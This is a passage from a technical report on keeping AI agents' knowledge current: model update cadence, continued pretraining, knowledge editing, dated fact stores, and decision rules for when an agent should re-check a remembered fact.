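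The ledger already linked the restaurant's district to the substation, so the hardest part of the job was largely done in advance. An agent that hadn't looked up the power supply couldn't have written the condition. The notices also used exact names and gave clear start and end times. All the names were fictional, so nothing in the models' weights contradicted the news. Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that real news is longer and less clear, and that their ledger accepts whatever it receives as true. A false report of a power cut could therefore lead an agent to change a sound plan.

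### Simulated days and real ones

Cheng and colleagues simulated delays, such as a three-month wait in a conversation about baggage, by changing the timestamps. Su and colleagues moved a virtual clock instead. A real wait and a simulated one look the same to the model when the messages and timestamps are identical.

Simulations mainly leave out what happens during the wait. The personal-assistant tasks of Lyu and colleagues took three to six turns on average and were capped at 30 steps. An agent that works for days may collect thousands of tool results, and its harness may condense older ones into a summary that omits when the agent observed each fact. Several people may edit the same records without telling it. The tests also mostly grade one answer or decision, while a real agent may take ten more steps based on an outdated price before anyone notices. Long tasks are probably harder than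 the tests in these respects.

In another respect, the tests are harder than real tasks, because information changes more often in them. Every scenario in Chao and colleagues' study contains a change that the agent must detect, and half of the decisions in Merimi and colleagues' study had to change. In real work, most of what an agent looks up will still be true a few days later. An agent that fails half of such tests could still finish most of its real tasks without this kind of mistake, but the studies don't show how many it would get wrong.

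Some research measures agents in real time. *AgentTime* (2026) runs them in the command-line harnesses developers use, including on long tasks, and tests whether they can estimate and control how long they work. It does not test whether their information is still correct. A more direct test would run agents for several days with a booking system or price list that actually changes, and compare each action with the state of that system when the agent acted.

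## Trials of updating the model or its store of facts

Most of the remedies so far leave the model unchanged and try to make the agent look things up at the right moment. Developers can also update the model's own knowledge, or give the agent a store of facts that records when each fact was true.

### How old a model's knowledge is in use

The simplest update is a new model. If a developer releases one every *m* months, with training data that is *d* months old at release, the knowledge in use ages from *d* months on release day to *d* + *m* months just before the next release. Its average age is *d* + *m*/2 months. If *d* is 5 and *m* is 6, the knowledge is between 5 and 11 months old, with an average of 8.

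Shortening *d* by a month lowers the average age by a month, twice as much as shortening *m* by a month. Releasing models twice as often would reduce the average age from 8 months to 6.5. Releasing them every six months with data only two months old, as with Fable 5.1, would reduce it to 5. No release schedule can bring the age below *d*, so a model will often be wrong about a price that changes every few months.

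The real figures are probably worse, because many agents stay on an older model after a new one comes out, and models know less about the period just before their cutoff. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that models' performance falls gradually as the gap between training and test dates grows, and that the drop is larger for text written after the training text than for text written before it.

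### Continued training on recent text

A developer can update a finished model without retraining it from scratch by training it further on text from after its cutoff. The usual worry is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model already knew. According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), developers commonly guard against this by mixing some of the old training data with the new.

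Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tried this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages, crawled between each model's cutoff and June 2025. They tested the models on true/false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. The table shows the true/false results as percentages of all questions. "Gained" means that a wrong answer became right, and "lost" means the reverse.

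| Model | After cutoff, gained | After cutoff, lost | Before cutoff, gained | Before cutoff, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3% | 13.1% | 26.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.6% | 15.6% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 21.5% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1% | 13.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 10.2% |

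Most models improved overall, even on older news, and their average on 13 general tests barely changed. But across all the training settings, they lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of this loss is probably noise, because a model that guesses on a true/false question is right half the time, and further training can flip its guess in either direction. Losses were generally smaller on multiple-choice questions, though two models lost more answers about older news than they gained.

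Öncel and colleagues attribute the gains on older news mainly to the crawls, in which 60% to 70% of the web addresses had appeared before. Those pages repeated old material, which helped preserve old knowledge. They may also have repeated old prices and the names of former office holders, but the trial didn't measure that. Its questions mainly test whether a model has learned about an event, not whether it has stopped giving an outdated answer.

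One of the trial's checks casts doubt on how much the models learned. The researchers wrote further questions from pages published after the training text ended. Five of the six models improved on these, by an average of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the main set of post-cutoff questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised pages. But the models can't have read about most of the events in these later pages, so much of the gain may come from something other than the new facts, such as more recent background knowledge or practice with similar text.

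The method takes fairly little computation for models of this size. The researchers ran everything on one machine with eight processors, and scores stopped improving within the first third of training. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals alone, worked about as well and used less memory, but took just as long. The gains survived later training to follow instructions, and the researchers recommend updating the model first. A developer who follows this advice has to repeat the later training, and presumably the safety tests, after every update.

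The results may not apply to the largest commercial models. The Llama models were originally trained on the most text and mostly gained the least. Öncel and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models learn new facts less easily, but the six models differ in too many other ways to establish whether this is true.

### Replacing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes selected weights to replace one fact and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. MEND (2021), one of the first methods, trained a small helper network to turn a correction into a weight change. ROME (2022) treated one of the model's middle layers as a lookup table and altered it so that a subject's name produced a new value. MEMIT (2022) spread thousands of such changes over several layers.

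Changing one fact usually changes others, and the RippleEdits test checks whether an edit also updates those related facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the test with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. The next table combines that example with results from *SUIT* (2025), which tested its own method and two others on 100 edits.

| What the question tests | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
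|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact under another name | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| A logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| A fact about the new value | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| The fact reached from another subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
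| A fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

The newer methods reliably changed the fact itself but updated less than half of its consequences. All three methods scored exactly zero on one part of the test, possibly because it had few questions, but the scores in the other rows aren't encouraging either. Those scores may even be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in 31.9% of its test questions about consequences, the answer already appeared in the edited fact, so a model could get them right by copying.

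An edited model could therefore name PayPal's new chief executive correctly but still give the old name when asked who runs the company that owns Venmo. Agents often reach facts in this indirect way.

Newer methods try to change related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a score 9.4% higher than the best earlier method on questions that combine two to four facts. But the method received the other changed facts needed for each question, so it didn't have to work them out. The scoring also counted a new answer as correct if it was more probable than the old one, which doesn't guarantee that the model would write it.

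Edits can also interfere with one another. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another. Fine-tuning is less targeted than editing but has the same purpose here. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and the test questions included whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

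When the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after training on the twentieth. With 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. A further experiment showed that whether the model remembered an earlier fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught the later ones. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. Most of the invented facts contradicted what the model knew about the world, so they may have been harder to retain than the name of a new commissioner.

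Real updates number far more than twenty. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 questions, or about 100,000 a month. Not all of these reflect changes in the world, because volunteers also add old facts, such as who supervised Omar Khayyám. At this scale, retrieval or ordinary fine-tuning could do better than specialised editing methods.

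### Tying facts to years

Ordinary training text seldom shows when each statement was true. A model trained on both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" may learn to give each team some probability. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) call this averaging in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They tried to prevent it by adding a label such as "year: 2018" to each piece of news text during training.

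On questions about facts that change, the labels raised the score modestly, from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100 for years in the training data and from 19.8 to 22.2 for the two years after it. When a model trained with the labels was updated with new text, it performed about as well as one retrained from scratch, needed only a thirtieth of the training steps, and kept its older knowledge. As questions named years further in the future, the model's uncertainty also grew fastest for facts that change often. An agent needs this kind of warning sign, but the evidence comes from a small set of hand-written questions and a model that is now very old.

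*TiMoE* (2025) extends the idea by training separate small models on text from different periods. To answer a question that includes a date, it combines the models but leaves out any trained on text from after that date. It scored about 3% higher than several much larger ordinary models and gave fewer outdated answers. In both studies, the benefit depends on the question including a date.

The order of the training text matters too. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, generated yearly records for 25,000 invented people from 2000 to 2024. In one record, John Ivy Bi works at Under Armour in 2010. They trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records shuffled. The models trained on shuffled records could identify where someone worked in any year, while those trained in chronological order could do so mainly for the last period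 in their training.

Zhao and Zhu attribute the difference to how much the year helps a model predict a given person's employer. A run of chronological records repeats the same employer for each person, so the year adds almost nothing and the model barely learns to use it. In shuffled records, different employers for the same person appear close together, and the model needs the year to predict the right one.

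Yet the chronological models were easier to update, taking 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. A developer may therefore have to give up some knowledge of the past to make updating easier. Most of an agent's work requires current facts, but an agent checking whether a clinic handled its records legally in 2019 needs the rule from that year. Zhao and Zhu propose arranging the data so that the model keeps stable older knowledge while recent facts remain easy to replace. Their models had fewer than 700 million parameters and learned from very tidy records. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) trained 6-billion-parameter models on web pages in chronological order, so chronological training is at least feasible at a larger scale.

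### Stores that record when a fact held

A page's date doesn't reliably show whether its contents are still true, because an old page can still be right and a new one can quote an old price. In *NuggetIndex*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) built a store that dates each fact separately.

A language model first breaks documents into single facts, or nuggets, such as one linking a company, the role of chief executive and a name. Ordinary code then gives each fact a start date and an end date. It takes the start date from a phrase such as "since 2019" or, without one, uses the document's date. It leaves the end date open unless the text gives one or a later revision of the page drops the statement.

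When two sources name different chief executives for the same period, the store compares their evidence. A newer name with at least two sources replaces the old one, and the store marks unresolved cases as contested. Before ranking facts for a question, the store removes those that have expired or don't apply to the date asked about.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 questions about facts that had changed over time, with GPT-4o mini writing the answers.

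| Method | Relevant facts retrieved | Relevant facts in the answer | Of those, valid on the date asked about | Answers with conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 49.7% | 14.3% | 84.0% | 16.1% |
| Passages filtered by document date | 0.2% | 11.1% | 92.1% | 14.8% |
| GraphRAG, a network of linked facts | 37.4% | 27.1% | 84.6% | 4.5% |
| NuggetIndex | 34.3% | 11.5% | 93.1% | 7.2% |

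Zerhoudi and colleagues emphasise the rise from 84.0% to 93.1% and state that it came with no loss of recall. Their results contradict the claim about recall, because NuggetIndex retrieved far fewer relevant facts than ordinary passage retrieval did. The date filter also reached 92.1% while retrieving almost nothing relevant, so a high score on this measure is weak evidence that a system finds current facts. The reduction in conflicting answers is better evidence. On a second set of questions that asked about the present without giving a date, NuggetIndex reduced conflicting answers from 23.0% to 1.0%.

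The store's main weakness is in detecting when a fact has stopped being true. It found only two thirds of the end dates, and a fact with no recorded end date stays active. Zerhoudi and colleagues offer an optional web search for old collections, but it runs only when the store has no active fact for the question. An outdated fact still marked active would prevent the search, much as confidence in a remembered answer stops a model from searching.

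The two-source rule could also cause delays. It protects the store from a single invented claim, but the new price of a text message may appear only on the provider's website. A developer would probably want to let an official price list or gazette replace an old fact without a second source.

Building the store cost $1.32 in model fees, and its roughly 57,000 facts took up 9.3 megabytes. The trial did little to test the store's system for retiring replaced facts, because only 84 of 69,903 facts were marked as replaced.

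### New weights or an outside store

| Approach | Delay | Cost | Coverage | What stays out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 5 to 11 months in the example above | Very high | Anything with enough training text | Changes after the cutoff and thinly documented ones before it |
| Continued training | Time to collect text, train and test again | Moderate for small models | Subjects in the new text | Facts that the new text barely mentions |
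| Knowledge editing | Short, once someone supplies the fact | Low for each fact | Only the facts someone lists | Many of their consequences |
| Training on dated text | The same as for any new model | Dating the text, plus training | Facts with reliable dates | Changes after the cutoff |
| Store with validity dates | Short, once the store has the new text | Low, plus a lookup for each use | The documents in the store | Facts whose end it missed, and the model's own memory |

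The argument for updating weights is that an agent relies on them even when it has no reason to look anything up. An outdated function that still runs may never prompt a search, and the confidence measures that Elbadry and colleagues tested are a poor guide to when to search. Training a model to search more readily would therefore catch only some of these errors. Updated weights could also improve the searches themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna put a former chief executive's name into its query, which a model with newer knowledge might not do.

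People can inspect and correct an outside store of facts. If the commissioner changes, someone can replace the entry the same day, see which document supports it and restore the old entry if the report was wrong. Weights are much harder to check. O'Neill and colleagues studied facts that the model could no longer use in any test question and found that its weights typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given the original statement. A model that doesn't repeat an old fact may therefore still store it.

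But a store helps only if the agent consults it and follows what it finds, and the experiments with supplied pages show that models don't always do so. A harness can ensure that the store is consulted by doing the lookup itself, as YUL does for package versions. This suits prices, version numbers and the names of office holders, which have a clear place in the agent's output and an official source, but not the many small assumptions in the agent's code and advice, which nobody could list in advance.

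Many developers have little choice, because they rent a model through a provider and can't edit its weights. The physiotherapy practice could keep its text-message price and its commissioner's name in a store of facts, but the way its agent writes code wouldn't change until the provider released a newer model.

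## When a remembered fact is worth checking

An agent can't look up every remembered fact that a store doesn't cover, so for each one it has to weigh the chance that the fact has changed against the effort and risk of checking. Decision theory provides a fairly simple rule for this, and an agent that follows it will often check facts that seem quite safe to rely on.

### How belief in a fact should fade

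Early planning programs treated a fact as true until something in their records made it false. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, illustrate the problem with a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can safely predict that it won't be there on the next ride, but not who will remove it or when. A program that needs a record of the removal will continue to list the newspaper as being on the train. A language model has the same problem with anything that changed after its cutoff.

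Dean and Kanazawa replaced this assumption with a survivor function, which gives the chance that a fact still holds some time after it became true. With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance after time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). In one of their examples, the chance that a truck is still waiting at a loading dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes, so it is 81% after one hour and 54% after three.

The same calculation works for the data-protection commissioner. Suppose commissioners serve for 60 months on average and the model's knowledge is 10 months old. The hazard rate is 1/60 per month, so the chance that the commissioner is still in office is e^(−10/60), or about 85%, which leaves about a 15% chance that the agent has the wrong name. With a constant rate, how long the commissioner had already served doesn't matter.

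The mean is easy to confuse with the half-life, the time by which half of such facts have changed. If the rate of change is constant, the half-life is 69% of the mean, or about 42 months here. Dean and Kanazawa's program uses the mean as the half-life, which would put the chance of a new commissioner at 11% instead of 15%.

### Changes that follow a calendar

A constant rate makes a change equally likely in every month, which is wrong for elections, scheduled releases and price reviews. Suppose every commissioner serves exactly one 60-month term. If the current one took office 20 months before the model's cutoff, there is no chance of a change in the 10 months after the cutoff. If they took office 55 months before, a change is certain. An agent that doesn't know the starting date should put the chance at 10/60, or 17%. A constant rate gives close to the same answer, so it can be about right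 on average across many offices even though it is wrong for each of them.

Assuming a constant rate of change can cause larger errors when prices are reviewed on fixed dates. Suppose a text-message provider reviews its price every 1 January and changes it at four reviews out of five. An agent that learned the price in early October can rely on it until 31 December, but by 2 January there is an 80% chance that it is wrong. A constant rate with the same average number of changes per year would put that chance at about 18% on both days.

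The agent should therefore use the schedule where it knows one. It often can, because a model trained in the spring may have learned that an election is due in September even though it can't know who won. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) divides changes into expected ones, such as the host of the next Winter Olympics, occasional ones, such as a new attorney general, and less predictable ones, such as which African country has the largest economy. A constant rate of change suits the occasional ones best.

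Dean and Kanazawa also noticed that exponential decay is steepest at the start, whereas many things are unlikely to change at first. If two similar trucks were waiting, their planner would load the later arrival first, which is probably wrong because the other driver has waited longer. They fixed this by adding an initial period in which belief doesn't fall. An agent could likewise keep its confidence that a newly elected official is still in office constant for an initial period.

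### When the rate is unknown

An agent often has to guess the mean tenure too. Suppose it can't tell whether a post changes hands every 30 months on average or every 90. After 10 months, the chance of a change is 28% in the first case and 11% in the second. If both cases are equally likely, the agent should average these chances to get 19%. Averaging the tenures first would give 60 months and a chance of 15%, which is too low.

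The time a fact has gone without changing is also evidence about how often it changes. If an agent learns that nobody new has taken the post in 60 months, the post is probably the kind that changes hands less often, and the chance of a change in the next 10 months falls from 19% to 14%. The longer a fact has lasted, the less likely it seems to change soon, even though the rate for each kind of post is constant.

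In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) studied 107 Wikipedia articles and simulated patient records, and found that in nearly every group of facts, those that had lasted longer were less likely to change. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give in courses with a planned end. A mixture of fast- and slow-changing facts within each group could explain much of this pattern. How long a fact lasted in the data is also a poor guide to changes in the world. The opening sentences of Wikipedia articles lasted a median of 43 days, but editors often reword a sentence when nothing has happened to its subject.

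An agent with no record of a fact changing can wrongly conclude that it never will. If a country created the commissioner's post six years before the model's cutoff and the first holder was still there at the cutoff, dividing the number of changes by the time gives a rate of zero, and the agent would never check. One correction is to start by treating every possible rate as equally likely. The chance that the fact survives another *t* months after the cutoff is then *T*/(*T* + *t*), where *T* is the number of months it had lasted by the cutoff. Here *T* is 72, so if the cutoff was 10 months ago, the chance of a change since then is 12%. This estimate is probably too high, because it gives very fast rates as much weight as slow ones, but it is safer than zero.

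Models can also learn to estimate how long facts last. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained a small language model to do this using dated Wikidata entries and news text. For real search questions whose answers change over time, the best predictions were within three years of the true duration 65% of the time. An estimate that is off by three years may be tolerable for a judge's term but is useless for a price. Zhang and Choi also point out that the pace of change can vary over time, as it has for the world's tallest building.

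Some agent memory systems already give old facts less weight, but these weights make more sense for deciding which memories to bring up first than for estimating the chance that a fact is still true. By default, *Springdrift* (2026) halves its confidence in every stored fact every 30 days, so a commissioner's name would keep less than 0.1% of its original confidence after 10 months. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) sets separate half-lives, from 4 days for logistical details to 19 days for facts about a person's identity. If its weights were chances of truth, nearly everything about a person's identity would change within six months.

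Discounting all facts for age at the same rate can do harm, even when it is used only for ranking. In a simulated store of facts, Karhade found that a single rate scored 0.015 for putting current facts first, compared with 0.274 for ignoring age. Separate rates raised the score to 0.260, which was still no better than ignoring age.

### What a check is worth

In 1966, Ronald Howard of Stanford introduced a theory of how much information is worth to someone making a decision. Information has value only if it could change the decision, and its value is the expected loss that a better decision avoids. *The Value of Information in War* gives the example of a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit. Going without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50, so a $20 umbrella is worth buying. With a perfect forecast, the owner would buy one only one time in ten, at an average cost of $2,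 so the forecast is worth $18.

An agent with a remembered fact can act on it or check it first. The choice depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the fact has changed.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong fact.
- *c* is the cost of a check.
- *q* is the chance that a check corrects a stale belief.
- *f* is the chance that a check spoils a true belief, for example by finding an outdated page.

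If the agent acts from memory, its expected loss is *pL*. If it checks first, it pays *c*, still loses *L* when the check fails to correct a stale belief, and also loses *L* when the check spoils a true one. The total is:

*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fL*

Checking is better when this total is less than *pL*, which simplifies to *c* + *fL* < *p*(*q* + *f*)*L*. Dividing by *L*(*q* + *f*) gives the break-even rule, which is to check when:

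*p* > (*c*/*L* + *f*)/(*q* + *f*)

Suppose a search costs 2 cents, including the tokens needed to read the results, and a letter to the wrong commissioner costs the practice $50 in delay and staff time. Then *c*/*L* is 0.0004. If the check corrects 90% of stale beliefs and wrongly changes 1% of true ones, it breaks even when the chance that the belief is stale is 0.0104/0.91, or about 1.1%. The 15% chance of a new commissioner is far above this. Checking reduces the expected loss from $7.68 to $1.21.

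The table shows how the result depends on the size of the loss, with everything else the same. The last column shows how old the model's knowledge can be before the commissioner's name needs checking, assuming a mean tenure of 60 months.

| Loss from a wrong name | Break-even chance of a change | Age at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.1% | 20 days |
| $50 | 1.1% | 21 days |
| $5 | 1.5% | 28 days |
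| 50 cents | 5.5% | 3.4 months |
| 5 cents | 45% | 3 years |

If a wrong name would cost more than a few dollars, the agent should check it when its information is about a month old, and even Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge was older than that on its release day. But if a wrong name would cost only 5 cents, as it might in a rough note that someone will rewrite anyway, checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the name has changed is at least 45%. The chance is only 15%, so the agent should use the name it remembers.

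The agent doesn't need a precise estimate of *L*, because the break-even chance hardly changes as *L* rises from $50 to $5,000. In that range, the break-even chance depends almost entirely on *f*, and it would still be 1.1% if searches were free. Developers therefore have more to gain from reducing how often searches spoil correct answers than from making searches cheaper.

Real checks may be much less reliable. The results for GPT-5 mini in Kale's audit make *q* about 0.68 and *f* about 0.11, which raises the break-even chance to 14%. A commissioner's name that is five months old has an 8% chance of having changed, so with a check like that it isn't worth checking even when $50 is at stake. Checking becomes worthwhile only when the knowledge is nearly nine months old. These figures are rough because most of the answers that searching corrected probably involved facts the model had never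 learned rather than facts that had changed.

Zhang and Choi used a much higher threshold, searching only when a change was at least 50% likely. With *q* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.01, that would make sense only if searching were about 45% as bad as giving a wrong answer. However, their search system was weak and got fewer than a fifth of the questions right even with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia. If searching has no drawback except that it spoils true answers as often as it corrects stale ones, the break-even chance of a change is exactly 50%. The system got 20.5% of the 322 questions right when it searched for 46% of them and 19.6% when it searched for all of them, a difference of about three answers.

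The formula also assumes that the agent will use the fact if it doesn't check. Sometimes it can leave the fact out instead, for example by addressing the letter to "The Commissioner". If omitting the name is less courteous, but only by an amount worth 50 cents, then checking the name is worth at most 50 cents.

*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) includes this option. It values a check that is always right at the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*G*, where *G* is the loss from setting aside a fact that still holds. The value is zero when the agent is certain that the fact has changed or certain that it hasn't, because the agent already knows whether to use it. An agent that needs the new name would still have to look it up.

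The test used an agent built on Qwen3-8B in a simulated world with 26 facts that were all true at the start. The agent could use up to 12 of every 100 actions for checks. It succeeded in 71.9% of the relevant steps when it weighed the value of each check, 61.9% when it checked doubtful facts without weighing the value of each check, and 51.1% when it made no checks. With no limit, the agent that didn't weigh its checks used 71% of its actions on them and still did worse than the agent that weighed them under the limit.

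Good estimates of the chance that a fact had changed mattered most. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with poorly calibrated ones, success fell by 13 percentage points, more than when they removed any other part of the method. In a second simulated world, a schedule based on published half-lives succeeded 68.3% of the time at first, but only 46.7% once facts changed at rates that didn't match those half-lives. Both worlds were scripted, so the results don't show how well an agent could estimate these chances for real prices and laws.

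### Beliefs that were wrong and beliefs that went out of date

A check may turn up a page that contradicts the agent's memory. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish two ways to take in such information. Revision is for new information about a world that hasn't changed, while update is for a world that has, as when a company raises an employee's salary by 5%. The old salary in its database was correct until the raise.

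The distinction affects what an agent can conclude. Suppose the agent knows that the physiotherapy practice uses exactly one of two text-message providers, A or B, but not which. If it learns that the practice has been using A all along, it can rule out B. But if it learns that the practice signed up with A this morning, it can't rule out B, because the practice may have already been using B and kept it.

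Cochrane's new verdict on antibiotics for children was a revision, because the evidence had improved but the drugs' effects hadn't changed. The appointment of a new commissioner calls for an update, because the fact itself has changed. A document that relied on a belief later revised was wrong from the start. If the fact was only updated, an old document may still be right for its date, so an agent shouldn't "correct" the commissioner's name on a letter from 2024.

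A model that calls true news impossible, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture, is treating an update (the world has changed) as a revision (its memory was wrong). The news and the memory conflict only if the world hasn't changed. Thousands of documents support the memory, but they all date from before the event, so they are very weak evidence about what happened later.

Suppose the agent finds a page that names a successor to the commissioner, and that it would be 90 times more likely to find such a page if the commissioner had changed than if not. If the agent starts with a 15% chance of a change, the page raises it to 94%. If it treats its memory as 99.9% certain, the page raises the chance of a change to only 8%, and the agent will probably dismiss it. The capture of a president is much less likely in advance than a change of commissioner, so an agent may reasonably want several good sources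 before it accepts the news.

Some early database research had a similar fault. *Logics for belief base updating* says that early approaches systematically rejected new information when it conflicted with what the database held, and calls this "clearly unsatisfactory". Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed an alternative, but *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) argues that their account of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

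When a page contradicts what an agent remembers, the agent may not know why. A different commissioner's name could mean that someone new has taken over or that the model never had the right name. The date of appointment often helps. If the commissioner was appointed after the model's cutoff, the agent should use the new name. If the appointment came well before the cutoff, the model's knowledge was already wrong or out of date when training ended, and the agent has more reason to doubt related facts.

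### Checking without a feeling of doubt

Cipollone and colleagues raise the objection, about coding agents, that an agent can't check a fact it doesn't doubt. If it is sure of the commissioner's name, it has no reason to work out whether the name is worth checking.

A rule based on the type of fact and the time elapsed works even when the model is confident about the fact. The harness or the agent identifies the name as an office holder's, looks up the rate for office holders, and uses it with the age of the model's knowledge to calculate *p*. The calculation leaves out the model's confidence in the name, which is a poor guide to later changes.

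Models seem better at recognising which types of fact can change than at doubting their own answers. Pletenev and colleagues asked 12 models whether the answers to questions would stay the same over time. Llama 3.1 70B did best, averaging 0.875 compared with 0.637 for random guessing, and a small classifier trained for the task scored 0.906. By contrast, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and whether the answer could change was at most 0.35. The classifier still made mistakes, such as labelling which social network is most popular as a permanent fact.

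An agent needs to check some types of fact more often than others, rather than being equally wary of every fact that could be out of date. When Zhang and Choi gave GPT-4 questions whose answers can change, it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79% of those whose answers hadn't. An agent that checked facts this indiscriminately would waste many searches.

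The rule requires the agent to list its assumptions. The models in these tests were given a question to classify, but an agent at work may put a name on a letter or a version number in a command without any such question. Dean and Kanazawa proposed a similar step for their factory robot. When it commits to a plan, it records why it chose that plan and a threshold at which it should reconsider.

For the booking service, the list might look like this in mid-October, when GPT-6 Astra's knowledge is five and a half months old. The mean lifetimes are invented, and the last two columns use the break-even chances from the two checks above, with $50 at stake.

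| Remembered fact | Mean lifetime | Chance of a change | Reliable check (1.1%) | Less reliable check (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current framework version | 3 months | 84% | Check | Check |
| Price of a text message | 12 months | 37% | Check | Check |
| Commissioner's name | 60 months | 9% | Check | Use memory |
| Retention period for records | 20 years | 2% | Check | Use memory |

Even the retention period is worth looking up with a reliable check. With the less reliable one, the agent should use its memory for the last two unless it has a better source. A lookup in an official gazette or on the authority's website would probably replace far fewer correct answers with wrong ones than a general web search, so the agent could treat it as a reliable check.

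The agent can add to its list after it has a draft. A second pass could pick out every name, price, version number and legal rule, much as YUL finds package versions in a file before the agent saves it. This would miss some assumptions that don't appear in the draft. For example, if the law didn't require a patient consent form in the spring, the agent may leave one out, and the draft will contain nothing to check. A developer could have the agent search for changes in data-protection law since the model's cutoff, which would catch the omission even if nobody had anticipated it.

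## Plans that rest on many remembered facts

An agent's plan usually needs several remembered facts to be right at once. If the four facts in the booking service's list change independently, the chance that all of them are still right is 0.16 × 0.63 × 0.91 × 0.98, or about 9%.

### How small doubts multiply

A plan can be unreliable even when each fact it rests on is very likely to be true. If a plan rests on 20 independent assumptions that are each 98% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one such plan in three contains at least one false assumption. For all 20 to have a 95% chance of holding, each would have to be about 99.7% likely.

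When every fact has a constant hazard rate, the rates add up. If 20 posts each change hands every 60 months on average, then on average one of them changes hands every three months. Merimi and colleagues apply this to their limit on what a fresh check can guarantee. In the example with a hazard rate of 2% a day and a three-day wait, the limit falls from 94% for one fact to 74% for five.

This arithmetic covers only the assumptions the agent has listed and treats all others as certain. In an example from *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy. It recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027, without checking whether it was open. When asked about the museum directly, the same model found the closure.

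Phukan and colleagues tested eight models on people who had died or left office since the models' cutoffs. When asked directly whether someone was still alive, models were right at least 96.5% of the time in nearly all configurations at high reasoning effort. When models were asked to suggest people, such as veteran computer scientists who could write a foreword, accuracy was typically 27.5 points lower. For people who had left office, the typical drop was 15 points. With a shared search tool, most failures on deaths happened because the model never searched to check its assumption that the person was alive. The researchers kept only requests for which the model always named the person when it couldn't search, so the drop would probably be smaller for requests without an obvious answer.

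### Changes that come together

Facts often change together. Suppose a plan uses 20 functions from one library. There is a 10% chance that the library has had a major release since the model's cutoff, and a major release breaks each function with probability 20%. Each function is then 98% likely to work, and the chance that all 20 work is 90%, compared with 67% if the functions broke independently.

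But failures are worse when functions change together. A plan with at least one broken function then has about four on average, compared with 1.2 when functions change independently. If the agent knows that each of the 20 functions is 98% likely to work but not how their failures are related, the chance that all 20 work could be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

Correlation also affects how much the agent learns from a check. If the agent tests one function and it works, the chance that each of the others is broken falls only from 2% to 1.6%. If the tested function is broken, that chance rises to 20%. Looking up whether there has been a major release is much more informative, because if there hasn't been one, none of the 20 functions is broken.

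An average rate of change can also mislead when a few items account for most of the changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard agents use to find and call outside tools. Over 89 days, the most active 5% of tool servers accounted for 61% of the changes to entries, and three quarters of the servers had no changes. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If that rate had compounded, 36% would have changed within 30 days, but only 12% did, because the same servers kept changing.

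If a plan relies on ten randomly chosen servers, the chance that all ten entries stay the same for a month is 1% at the compounded rate and 28% at the measured rate. An entry may change only in its version number, and Bharti did not observe whether the tools themselves behaved differently.

### Which fact to check first

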